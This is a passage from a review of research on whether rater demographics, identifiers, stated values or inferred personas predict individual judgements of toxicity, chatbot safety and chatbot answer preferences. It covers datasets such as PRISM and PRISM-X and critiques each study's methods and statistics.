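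With new raters, all these advantages disappeared. The identifier could not help because the model had never seen the new raters' numbers. The four attributes made almost no difference either, although the model had seen many people of the same age, gender, race or education. Deng and colleagues also found no benefit for new people. On the sentiment data, their rater vectors lowered BERT's accuracy from 43.9% to between 37.0% and 40.8%.

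With 25 new people in the safety data, this test could easily miss a modest effect of the labels. The confidence intervals reflect repeated training runs, so they give little indication of how the results would change with another sample of raters. The sentiment data, with 297 new people, are a better test, and the labels were of negligible use there too.

### Recognising a person by a rare profile

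The two tests seem to contradict each other. If the attributes teach the model something about how groups rate, they should improve its predictions for new members of those groups as well as for raters it has already seen. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters are White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one is a Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree. If that man finds most tweets intimate, the model can learn to expect high ratings from his combination. This improves its predictions for him without teaching it anything about other Black men of his age and education.

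To see how large this effect can be, suppose demographics have nothing to do with how people rate. Of 100 raters, half call 80% of comments toxic and half call 20% toxic. Forty raters each have a unique combination of attributes, and the other 60 share theirs with many people, half of them strict and half lenient. A model that learns the usual rating for each combination will be right 80% of the time for the 40 and 50% of the time for the 60, or 62% overall. The earlier example with A-type and B-type raters also gave 62%, but there the groups did differ. With new raters, accuracy in this example would fall to 50%.

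To test their suspicion, the researchers compared two sets of familiar raters: people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and people with the most common combinations. The attributes improved predictions most for people with unique combinations, and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the others. If the model had learned how groups rate, the attributes should have helped with both sets, and perhaps more with the common combinations, for which it had more data.

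The researchers also discuss the possibility that people with rare demographic combinations have had unusual experiences that affect how they judge texts, in which case the demographics themselves would matter. Testing on new raters cannot check this, because nobody else has the same combination. The researchers consider recognition more likely because an explicit identifier helps so much, and the failure with new raters supports this view.

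Shuffling complete profiles among the raters would be a more direct control. Each person would get someone else's age, gender, race and education, in a profile as rare as their own. If the shuffled profiles predicted familiar raters' ratings just as well, recognizing individual raters would explain the whole gain. The 2023 experiment shuffled only single attributes, and the 2025 study compared rare and common profiles without shuffling them.

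The researchers also note that the language models may not be the problem. Earlier work on several datasets, including three of their five, found that rater characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings. A model cannot learn much from a weak pattern, especially with only a few hundred raters. They expect larger effects where the texts concern the raters' own groups, such as when Black and White people judge anti-Black remarks.

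### Race, attitudes and social media use

The most important contrary evidence comes from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They trained RoBERTa to predict individual ratings in Kumar's data from the comment and a short description of the rater. The description could include demographics (such as race, religion and politics) and survey answers about the rater's online life, such as which kinds of sites they used, whether they had seen toxic content and whether they thought it was a problem. They measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

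| Information about the rater | Average error (points on the 0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Gender | 1.0 |
| Political leaning | 1.0 |
| Race | 0.88 |
| Whether toxic comments are a problem | 0.87 |
| Race, view of toxic comments and social media use | 0.79 |
| All demographics | 0.79 |
| All survey answers | 0.79 |
| All demographics and an identifier | 0.85 |
| All demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

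Here demographics improved predictions but identifiers did not, the reverse of what Orlikowski and colleagues found. A rater's race, whether they consider toxic comments a problem, and which social media they use together predicted ratings as well as all the demographics did. Combining demographics with survey answers worked better still, lowering the error to 0.69.

The identifier probably failed because of its format. The original data had no rater numbers, so Fleisig and colleagues gave each distinct set of answers its own number and put it in front of the text. Deng and his co-authors did something similar with the sentiment ratings, which lowered BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 39.2%, while learned vectors for the same people raised it to 64.6%. Small language models apparently cannot make much use of an arbitrary number in the text, and Fleisig and her co-authors offer a similar explanation.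 They also report that Jury Learning, an earlier system with a different design, reached an error of 0.61 on the same data when it used identifiers along with demographics, which is better than any result in the table. Without identifiers, its error was 0.81.

The full descriptions may also have succeeded partly because they identified individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person, so a complete description nearly always pointed to a single rater. The researchers split the data by comment, and each person gave about 20 ratings, so almost everyone in the test must also have had ratings in the training data. They did not report a test with new raters or with shuffled descriptions.

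But recognition of individual raters cannot explain the result with three facts. According to the paper's appendix, an average of 31 people shared each combination of answers, with a standard deviation of 142. Most raters belong to the large groups, so these figures imply that the average rater shared a combination with several hundred others. If the drop from 0.88 to 0.79 is real, it must come from something that people with the same answers have in common.

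The gain of 0.09 from the three facts may partly reflect variation in training. A model given a rater's gender should do at least as well as one given no information about the rater, because it can ignore the gender. Yet its error was 1.0, compared with 0.88 without any information. This difference of 0.12 must come from the training itself, and it is larger than the 0.09 gain. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of the gain would remain after retraining.

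One of the three facts is the rater's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, and someone who says they are not is likely to call fewer comments toxic. This opinion was the best single predictor of individual ratings, slightly ahead of race, although neither helped much alone. Raters' stated attitudes may therefore predict their ratings better than most demographic labels do, at least when the attitudes concern the same subject as the ratings.

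Fleisig and her co-authors were particularly interested in comments that target the rater's own group, where one might expect demographics to matter most. For these ratings, demographics and survey answers lowered the error from 0.89 to 0.73, a reduction of 18%, slightly less than the 22% for all ratings. Labels are still useful in such cases for identifying whom to ask, even if they do not predict that person's opinion especially well.

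### Models designed around demographics

More recent models give demographics a larger role and are reported to predict ratings better. Beating a text-only model doesn't show that demographics caused the improvement if the new model also takes the rater's identity as input. The most informative baselines would be the same model without demographics and the same model with shuffled demographics.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each input to two or three of several small networks so that different networks can specialise in the judgements of different groups. The gate receives the text and two vectors, one for the rater's demographics and one for the individual rater. On Kumar's data, the model had a lower error than five competing methods in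 every demographic group. Results on the other four datasets were more mixed, and on chatbot safety the best method was a Llama model trained using the approach of Orlikowski and colleagues.

The competitors included a text-only model and the rater vectors of Deng and his co-authors, neither of which uses demographics, but they also have a different architecture. The main results don't include the same mixture of experts without demographics or with shuffled demographics. The better predictions could therefore come from the demographics, the architecture or the way the model combines demographics with the rater vectors.

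The result on Kumar's data is harder to dismiss than the others. Only 40% of its raters appeared in both training and test, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four datasets. An individual's vector is useless if that person wasn't in the training data, so demographics may have helped predict ratings from people who appeared only in the test set. The raters also had 2,535 combinations of attributes, with an average of about seven people each, which makes it less likely that the model was using demographics to identify individuals. Xu and colleagues could have tested whether demographics helped with new raters by scoring new and familiar raters separately.

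They also found that different networks specialised in different subgroups, for example by race in the politeness data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a term in the training objective encourages such specialisation.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that the 2023 experiment on group layers gave too pessimistic a result, because it tested one attribute at a time and because an output layer for each rater cannot learn much from about 20 ratings. The second objection is reasonable, since anything a group layer learned about women in general had to pass through thousands of barely trained individual layers.

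Their own model turns a rater's full set of attributes into a vector and combines it with a representation of the text. Training moves two raters' vectors closer together when they give the same text the same label and farther apart when they disagree. They tested the model on Kumar's data and on a hate-speech dataset, using three language models to represent the text. The scores below are F1 for the toxic or hateful category.

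| Language model for the text | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The paper's main text reports the results with Sentence-BERT, where demographics seem to make an enormous difference. With BERT and RoBERTa, nearly all of the gain on hate speech disappears, and the rest is within the variation between runs. The large gain in the first row is therefore mostly due to an unusually poor text-only model. On toxicity, demographics still improve BERT and RoBERTa by about 0.03.

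Even that gain has two other possible explanations. First, the text-only model learned from the majority verdict on each comment, whereas the model with demographics learned from individual ratings, and this difference in training could account for the gain. Second, the model with demographics may have recognized individual raters from their profiles. Judging from the reported numbers of raters, about two thirds of those in the toxicity test and practically everyone in the hate-speech test also had ratings in the training data. Zhang and Çöltekin did not test shuffled profiles, and the richer combinations of attributes they recommend also identify individuals better.

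They then checked whether raters with similar vectors belonged to the same groups. In a map of the hate-speech raters, White and non-White people were in partly separate regions, and so were people with different incomes. Of a rater's 50 nearest neighbours, 83% were of the same race, compared with 69% expected by chance. The figures were 71% and 34% for income, and 63% and 24% for education.

The model calculates each vector from the rater's demographics, so two people with identical attributes get identical vectors even if they disagree about every comment. People who share most of their attributes would usually start out close together, before any training on ratings. The separation in these figures therefore can't show how closely types inferred from ratings match race or income. Comparing the trained vectors with untrained ones would at least show how much the ratings changed the arrangement.

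### Clusters of raters in sentiment and toxicity data

Deng and his co-authors formed their vectors without using demographics, so their clusters are better evidence of a match. They sorted the vectors, each of which summarises one sentiment rater's past ratings, into five clusters and compared the raters' demographics. The most common demographic features differed between clusters. They chose the number of clusters from a plot, and their main analysis gives neither a measure of agreement such as the adjusted Rand index nor a comparison with random clusters. With five clusters and many demographic features, some differences would arise by chance.

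The way they construct the vectors also limits what the clusters can mean. Each label, from "very negative" to "very positive", has its own vector, and a rater's vector is the average over the labels that the person gave:

rater's vector = Σ (share of the rater's ratings with label l) × (vector of label l)

The formula includes how often a person uses each label but not which texts they apply it to. Two people who each call half of the tweets negative get the same vector, even if they pick different halves. The clusters therefore group people who use the scale in similar ways, which is close to grouping them by how strictly they rate. The clusters may differ in age or education, but that would not show that their members find different tweets negative.

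Sorensen and colleagues applied their value profiles to a sample of Kumar's data with 864 raters, 37,000 ratings and 18 demographic labels. Unlike the other studies of these data, theirs tested raters who were absent from training but had some known ratings. Together, the 18 labels added little information, and the gain was not statistically significant. Past ratings improved the predictions significantly, and profiles written from those ratings kept more than 70% of their usable information.

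Grouping people into four clusters by their past ratings predicted ratings better than grouping them by religiosity, the best single demographic label. But the clusters kept as little as about 20% of the information in past ratings, whereas two clusters kept more than half in the political survey and in DICES. The researchers suggest that either their algorithm missed the best clusters or disagreement about toxicity doesn't fall into a few types.

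The number of ratings per person may be another reason. The average rater in this sample gave about 43 ratings, and the algorithm used around half of them to choose a cluster, whereas it used about 200 per person in DICES. It must therefore have put more people in the wrong cluster here. A fair comparison would repeat the DICES analysis with only 20 known ratings per person.

### Which method wins with which information

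| What the model has | Best available method | What group labels add |
|---|---|---|
| A new rater's labels, but no ratings | Text alone is about as good as text and labels | Little or nothing in most tests |
| A new rater's labels and some past ratings | Past ratings, followed by a value profile | Too little to replace the ratings |
| Many of the rater's own ratings in training | A learned vector, or an identifier in a large model | Nothing measurable beyond the identifier |

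The last row has the strongest support, because both experiments by Orlikowski and his co-authors back it with very different models. It also explains why demographic models can look successful when the test includes raters the model saw in training. If the model has no usable identifier, a detailed demographic profile is the next best way to find a person's past ratings.

The evidence for the middle row comes mainly from one study of Kumar's data, but the DICES results agree with it. Past ratings predict better than labels there even for people the model has never seen before, so their advantage doesn't come only from recognising familiar people.

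The first row is the least certain. True group differences of a few points could improve predictions slightly but go undetected in a test with 25 or 50 new people, and neither Xu's nor Fleisig's results rule this out. If a service can ask a newcomer only one question, asking about toxic comments may well be better than asking about age or gender, but Fleisig and her co-authors tested that question almost entirely on people whose other ratings the model had already seen.

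## PRISM: chatbot preferences linked to demographics and stated values

People who rate safety or toxicity judge how bad a text is. Developers also train chatbots on which of several answers a person likes best. PRISM is the most detailed public record of such preferences and the people who hold them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the chatbot preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to a survey of who they are and what they want from AI.

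### What the participants did

The participants filled in the survey in late 2023. It asked for their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and country, and how they used chatbots. It also recorded their stated values by asking them to write instructions for how an AI model should behave, describe their own guiding principles in a few sentences, and score the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

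Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. They wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four of 21 models answered each prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers per turn. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings.

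The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. It includes samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other participants came from 33 smaller country studies. All participants spoke English, and the group was skewed towards White, Western and educated people.

Nearly all participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and gave these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should share their values, scoring this 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26. The survey scores correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers. Stated values may therefore be a poor guide to ratings, even when those values are about chatbots.

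### Topics and model rankings by group

Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether group labels predicted who raised which topic. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the effects were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

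These are differences of degree. The researchers examined small neighbourhoods of similar prompts and found that 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked roughly whether God exists.

The researchers also ranked the 21 models for each region, using a method related to Google's PageRank. A random walk moves between models, more often towards those that won more direct comparisons, and a model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

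A shift of seven places out of 21 could easily be chance. Outside the UK and US samples, about 900 people were spread over seven regions, or roughly 130 per region. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole pool, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that none clearly led. When models are this close, a small change in scores can move one of them several places.

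A separate simulation gives better evidence that group labels matter. The researchers simulated different panels of 100 Americans, each choosing one model for everybody, and measured how much various groups liked the result. All-male panels chose worse models for the population than representative panels did. All-White panels seemed to do slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not White. Balancing a panel by labels can therefore protect a minority even if the labels are a poor guide to any individual's preferences. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it next to three others.

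### Differences in taste and differences in subject

Because people wrote their own prompts, it is hard to tell whether two groups like different answers or ask different questions. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, if men asked about aliens more often than women and GPT-4 was weak on that topic, men would rate GPT-4 lower even if both groups wanted the same from an answer.

A variation on the earlier worked example shows that differences in what people ask about can look like large differences in preference. Suppose everyone prefers the cautious answer to a political question 80% of the time and the cautious answer to a practical question 20% of the time. If older people ask about politics in 70% of their conversations and younger people in 30%, older people will choose the cautious answer 62% of the time and younger people 38% of the time. Groups 1 and 2 in the first section had the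 same figures because they contained different types of people, whereas everyone in this example is of the same type.

The same problem affects preference types inferred from ratings. If some people asked only about politics and others only about cooking, an algorithm that ignored the prompts would find a cautious type and a direct type. To reduce the problem, the researchers based their rankings on people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Topics can still differ within a type of conversation, since one person may choose abortion as a controversial subject and another may choose a local football club.

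Comparing only people who asked the same question would better isolate differences in taste, but few people did, and they seldom saw the same answers because four models can be drawn from 21 in 5,985 ways. The researchers report that preferences still differed within groups of near-identical prompts. This suggests that taste matters too, but these groups are too small to show how much.

PRISM's lack of shared items also rules out some of the measures used on DICES, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which needs several people to rate the same thing. Without shared items, a multilevel model can't cleanly separate a harsh rater from one whose questions happened to get bad answers, so the 2.7% of rater variance that Saakyan and his co-authors attributed to demographics in PRISM may partly reflect what people asked.

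### Simple or nuanced answers

Sorensen and colleagues included PRISM in their study of value profiles. They used only the opening turn of each conversation and had the decoder predict which of the person's two highest-rated answers the person rated higher. This is a hard test because the person liked both answers. Most people had about six such choices, so a profile draws on about three, compared with nearly forty answers in the political survey.

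The clusters differ mainly in how much detail people want. One description includes "Appreciates simplicity" and another "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". People could plausibly differ in this way, and the difference has no obvious link to age or nationality. However, the researchers compared clusters with labels only for the political survey and DICES, so it is unknown whether the two kinds of PRISM rater differ demographically.

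It is also doubtful whether the clusters are real. The table gives the accuracy with its margin of error over five random splits.

| Information about the person | Correct predictions | Usable information (nats per choice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% ± 2.0 | 0 |
| Gender | 57.1% ± 1.9 | 0.002 |
| Age | 58.9% ± 0.9 | 0.004 |
| Ethnicity | 57.8% ± 1.4 | 0.000 |
| Own description of values | 58.9% ± 1.6 | 0.006 |
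| Own instructions for AI | 59.6% ± 0.7 | 0.011 |
| Order of the survey's statements | 60.4% ± 0.6 | 0.013 |
| All 20 survey fields | 58.6% ± 1.6 | 0.005 |
| One of two clusters | 60.2% ± 0.6 | 0.012 |
| One of four clusters | 58.2% ± 2.1 | 0.010 |
| One of eight clusters | 56.2% ± 2.1 | 0.000 |
| Own value profile (written by Gemini) | 60.4% ± 1.6 | 0.020 |
| Up to 8 past choices | 58.0% ± 2.4 | 0.009 |

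Two clusters improved the predictions slightly less than a survey field that should reveal nothing about a person's taste, so their seemingly clear margin over no information may not reflect taste either. Judging by its name, that field, one of 20, records only the order in which the survey displayed its statements about AI. Its improvement probably comes from how well each decoder happened to train on so few examples. Any gain of about 0.01 nats in this table could have the same cause, including the gain from people's own instructions for AI.

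Eight clusters also did worse than two, and profiles appeared to contain more than twice as much information as the choices they summarised. Sorensen and his co-authors warn that their PRISM decoders may be undertrained, and base their main conclusions on larger datasets. The profiles also affected forecasts less predictably on PRISM. Gemini matched forecasts to profiles correctly 80% of the time, compared with over 90% on the political survey and DICES.

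### Inferred personas and demographics

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used more of each person's ratings. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model looks at pairs of answers that a person has compared, guesses which one the person preferred, and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, and keeps the set that best predicts some of the person's other choices.
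2. From these explanations the model writes a persona, a short description of the person's preferences.
3. With the persona in hand, it repeats the first step to find the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The researchers tested the method on about 720 PRISM participants, with a median of 22 comparisons each. They kept only prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, and dropped comparisons where five language models all agreed. The remaining choices are therefore harder to predict than usual, but they are also where a person's type should matter most.

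In an appendix, the researchers compare the personas with demographics. They converted each persona to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, plotted the results in two dimensions, and coloured the plot by one demographic category at a time. People in the same group did not clearly cluster together, and the researchers conclude that personas capture something other than demographics.

This is weak evidence that tastes cut across groups, because it relies on looking at a map, without an adjusted Rand index or a test of whether neighbours share a label more often than chance. The comparison also means little unless the personas are accurate, and the prediction results give reason to doubt that they are.

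| Correct predictions on PRISM | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Trained on everyone's choices, no information about the person | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
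| Trained on everyone's choices, with persona | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The margin of error is a little over one point in the first five rows and nearly two points in the last two. With the largest model, a persona alone predicted a person's choices no better than no information did. A persona that doesn't help predict its subject's choices would probably not correlate with age or country, even if people's real tastes did.

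Personas weakly reflect what people say they want. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether a persona strongly matched the wishes a participant had stated in the survey. For personas written by the largest model, 56% of the true pairs were rated strong matches, compared with 46–47% of random pairs. The high rate for random pairs suggests that many of the wishes and personas are so general that they fit almost anyone.

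The researchers conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. This holds for the largest model, by about four points, but not for the smallest, where demographics scored 55.0% and no version of SynthesizeMe exceeded 52.2%. A small model apparently can't infer much from a list of someone's past choices.

The last two rows matter more than either comparison. A model trained on everyone's choices predicted a person's choice correctly 62–64% of the time without any information about that person, and adding personas made no clear difference. The pattern was the same for the Chilean policy choices.

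### Looking for individual preferences directly

PRISM may contain individual preferences that written descriptions miss. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for them without using words at all. A language model turns each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, e, and the score that person u gives the answer is

score = eᵀV(w̄ + δᵤ)

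V is a small set of directions in which answers can differ, w̄ is how much people in general care about each direction, and δᵤ is how person u's weights differ from w̄. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into choices. Setting every δᵤ to zero gives everyone the same preferences, so the shared and individual parts can be tested separately.

For 1,029 PRISM participants, the researchers found that predictions from a person's own fitted preferences were about as accurate as predictions from those of a randomly chosen other person. In the same comparison on artificial data with strong individual preferences, predictions from a person's own preferences were 40 percentage points more accurate.

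Eldagla and colleagues tested whether PRISM has too little data per person by adding an artificial preference to it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the data would have been enough to find a strong preference of that kind. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones that take another form. For example, someone who wants blunt answers about politics and gentle ones about health might not fit a single direction.

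The null result also does not rule out differences between groups. A tendency too weak to detect in one person's two or three dozen comparisons could be clear in the average of 300 people, as it was with the safety ratings.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide indirect evidence on whether preferences match rater groups. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, so that each comparison was sometimes in the training data and sometimes held out. They then examined which features of a comparison explained how well the model did on it. The most important feature was which chatbots had written the answers. The 77 items of information about the raters were only modestly predictive.

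The reward model had no information about who was rating, so it modeled average taste. If some groups had tastes very different from the majority's, it should have mispredicted their choices, and group labels should have predicted those errors. The labels predicted the errors only modestly, which suggests that no large group in PRISM wants something radically different from everyone else, though a group too small to affect the overall result could.

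The model tended to predict that people would prefer longer answers and answers that complied with the request. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the comparisons it got wrong unless it memorised them were often ones where the person had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. This could reflect a minority who appreciate simplicity, but it could equally be that everyone likes a brief answer to certain questions.

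### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

The studies so far predict choices that people had already made. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to try chatbots adapted to them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four versions of Llama:

- **Base:** the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as Meta released it.
- **Pooled tuning:** the same model, trained further on all the PRISM preferences together.
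- **Individual tuning:** the same training, except that the model also learns ten vectors for each person, which it receives before the person's prompt. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that everyone shares.
- **Prompting:** an untuned model that receives a description of the person. For half of the participants this contained only demographics such as age, gender and employment. For the other half it also contained a summary, written by GPT-4o, of their past conversations, ratings and stated preferences. Some participants got the 8-billion model and others a 70-billion one.

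Each participant completed four trials, covering the three types of conversation from the original study and emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote a prompt, saw one unlabelled answer from each of four models, and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for each.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Weekly payment compared with base | Average length of first answer |
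|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, but individual tuning was only slightly better than pooled tuning. The gap in first choices corresponds to about 53% against 47% in a direct choice between the two, and its significance was borderline (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). When people ranked the models after a full conversation, the gap was not significant (p = 0.31). The ratings, which are more sensitive, did show a difference of 1.46 points out of 100.

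### The penalty for prompting

People rated models that were told only their demographics about seven points lower than the base model, and models that also had a summary of their preferences did no better than the base model. The average ratings were 52 with demographics alone, 59 with the summary added, and 65 for the individually tuned model. The base model's average must have been about 59, since it was 5.8 points below individual tuning.

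Most of that loss may be due to answer length rather than demographics. Kirk and colleagues found that every additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The prompted models' answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would be expected to multiply their odds by about 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompting penalty in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

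Length also explains part of tuning's success. Another 49 characters should multiply the odds by about 1.25, while the observed multipliers were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. Individual tuning kept a significant advantage over the base model after adjusting for length, so it probably captured something besides a preference for longer answers.

Demographic prompting is a poor test of whether groups have different tastes. The model has to predict what, say, a retired woman would like, and its prediction may be wrong or patronising even if retired women do share a preference. The models were also small by current standards, and Kirk and her co-authors expect prompting to work better with the best models.

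In the same study, a stronger model, GPT-4o, simulated each participant using their demographics, their instructions for AI and their description of their values. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read their real conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations in their place, about the same as always picking the individually tuned model. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so GPT-4o missed much of what was consistent in their preferences, partly because it was strongly biased towards whichever model it saw first.

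### Whether people had changed

Participants' preferences seem to have changed little since 2023, so change over time probably doesn't explain why individual tuning gained so little. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but when the researchers showed participants the instructions for AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half chose to edit them, mostly with small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

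This makes a large change in stated values unlikely, but stable statements are weaker evidence about whether ratings have changed. People can easily agree with what they wrote earlier, particularly if they wrote that they wanted accuracy and politeness. Someone could still agree with their whole statement and yet have come to prefer shorter answers after two years of daily use.

### What a small individual gain means for types

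A preference type is a coarser description of a person than a set of individual vectors. In PRISM-X, each person's vectors are a mixture of shared components, so sorting people into types amounts to giving each person a single component. Group labels are usually coarser still. Individual vectors, the most detailed of these descriptions, improve on pooled tuning by only 1.46 points, so types based on ratings or demographics would probably add less.

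That would follow if the vectors were accurate, but with only about six conversations per person, they are bound to be noisy. Types could then do better than individual vectors because each type pools data from hundreds of people, and country or age could do better for the same reason. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what researchers have managed to extract from PRISM than about how much people really differ.

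Pooled tuning may also have adapted the model to individuals without using any information about who they were. Kirk and her co-authors point out that a model can learn which answers people like for each kind of question. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain tone, the pooled model can use that tone whenever someone asks about religion. The link between people's preferences and the subjects they ask about, which makes PRISM hard to interpret, would then help the pooled model. A person's type would add information only where people ask the same question and want different answers.

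The average could also hide a minority who benefit much more. If one person in ten gained 15 points from individual tuning and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1.5 points, almost exactly what the study found. Such a minority would be an important type, but four trials per person are probably too few to identify its members reliably.

Still, the shared component was surprisingly large. Although the participants came from dozens of countries and wanted contradictory things, pooled tuning provided about three quarters of the gain in ratings that individual tuning did. This was partly because participants shared a liking for specific answers, flattery and friendliness. The tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones on all three, and people rewarded them for it even after the researchers adjusted for length.

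Types may also look weaker in PRISM than in DICES because the tasks differed. The DICES clusters differed mainly in strictness, which doesn't affect a choice between two answers, because a harsh rater who takes 20 points off both still prefers the same one. PRISM choices can reveal only types that prefer different answers, and those differences may be subtler. Types may also have been easier to detect in DICES because the average rater gave about 400 ratings of conversations that many others had rated.

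PRISM-X did not include a model tuned to a group or to a cluster. Using the same design, researchers could train vectors for each country, age band and cluster of raters, then have people compare the resulting models blind. If people preferred the cluster models to the country models when the numbers of groups were equal, that would show that preference types are useful for tailoring the answers people read. People would probably also be more comfortable with methods that learn from explicit judgements and stated preferences. Participants rated the acceptability of these methods at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer what people want from things like demographics or chat history.

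## Community Alignment and HUMAINE: differences by country and by age

PRISM was a poor test of group labels because it had few people in most regions, and participants rarely asked the same questions or saw the same answers. Later studies recruited many more people from chosen groups, and some also drew everyone's questions and answers from a common pool. If country, age or politics affects what people want from a chatbot, these studies should be able to detect it.

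### The same answers in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the US. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked the best of four answers to each. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

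For 70% of the requests, three of the four answers differed along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, either from traditional to secular values or from survival to self-expression. Two represented opposite ends of the axis and the third was balanced. A Llama model wrote these three, and the researchers selected and labelled them. The fourth was the model's default answer. A person's score on an axis is the average of their choices, with 1 point for each secular (or self-expressive) answer, 0.5 for each balanced one and 0 for each traditional (or survival) one. The main analysis excludes choices of the default answer.

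The scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. Within each country, people's scores varied widely around the balanced midpoint, and a substantial share of people fell in each quarter of the map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two axes do not explain differences between countries on these requests.

The finding about countries is the firmer of the two, because averages over 3,000 people are precise and should have revealed even a small national difference in the scores. The researchers suspect that none appeared because the requests were everyday ones. Inglehart and Welzel derived their axes from questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, and a person's views on these don't necessarily affect which wedding toast they like.

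The finding about individuals is less certain because each person's score is based on very few choices. An American saw about 14 requests of the relevant kind and chose the default answer 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per axis. Random picks among the three labelled answers would also have centred the scores on "balanced" and put about 14% of people in each quarter of the map. The paper doesn't report whether people who preferred traditional answers to some requests also preferred them for others. People in the same country clearly chose different answers, but this doesn't show that they have stable traditional or secular tastes, which a preference type would require.

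The choices that the main analysis leaves out do differ by country. People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Guesses about whether someone chose the default would be right 57% of the time if we knew their country, compared with 51% if we didn't. Country would provide about 0.015 nats of usable information per choice, which is still little, though several times what it provided for the DICES safety ratings.

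It is unclear what this difference means. The default answers mostly leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, so leaving them out may have removed a real difference in values between countries. People may also have liked the default for its directness, and translation may have made it less direct. Indian respondents may also have answered less carefully, since random clicking would produce a rate of 25%.

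### Variation in values within countries

Cross-cultural psychologists have found a similar pattern in values that people state directly. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analyzed data on about 169,000 people from surveys of students and teachers in 67 countries, surveys of representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values.

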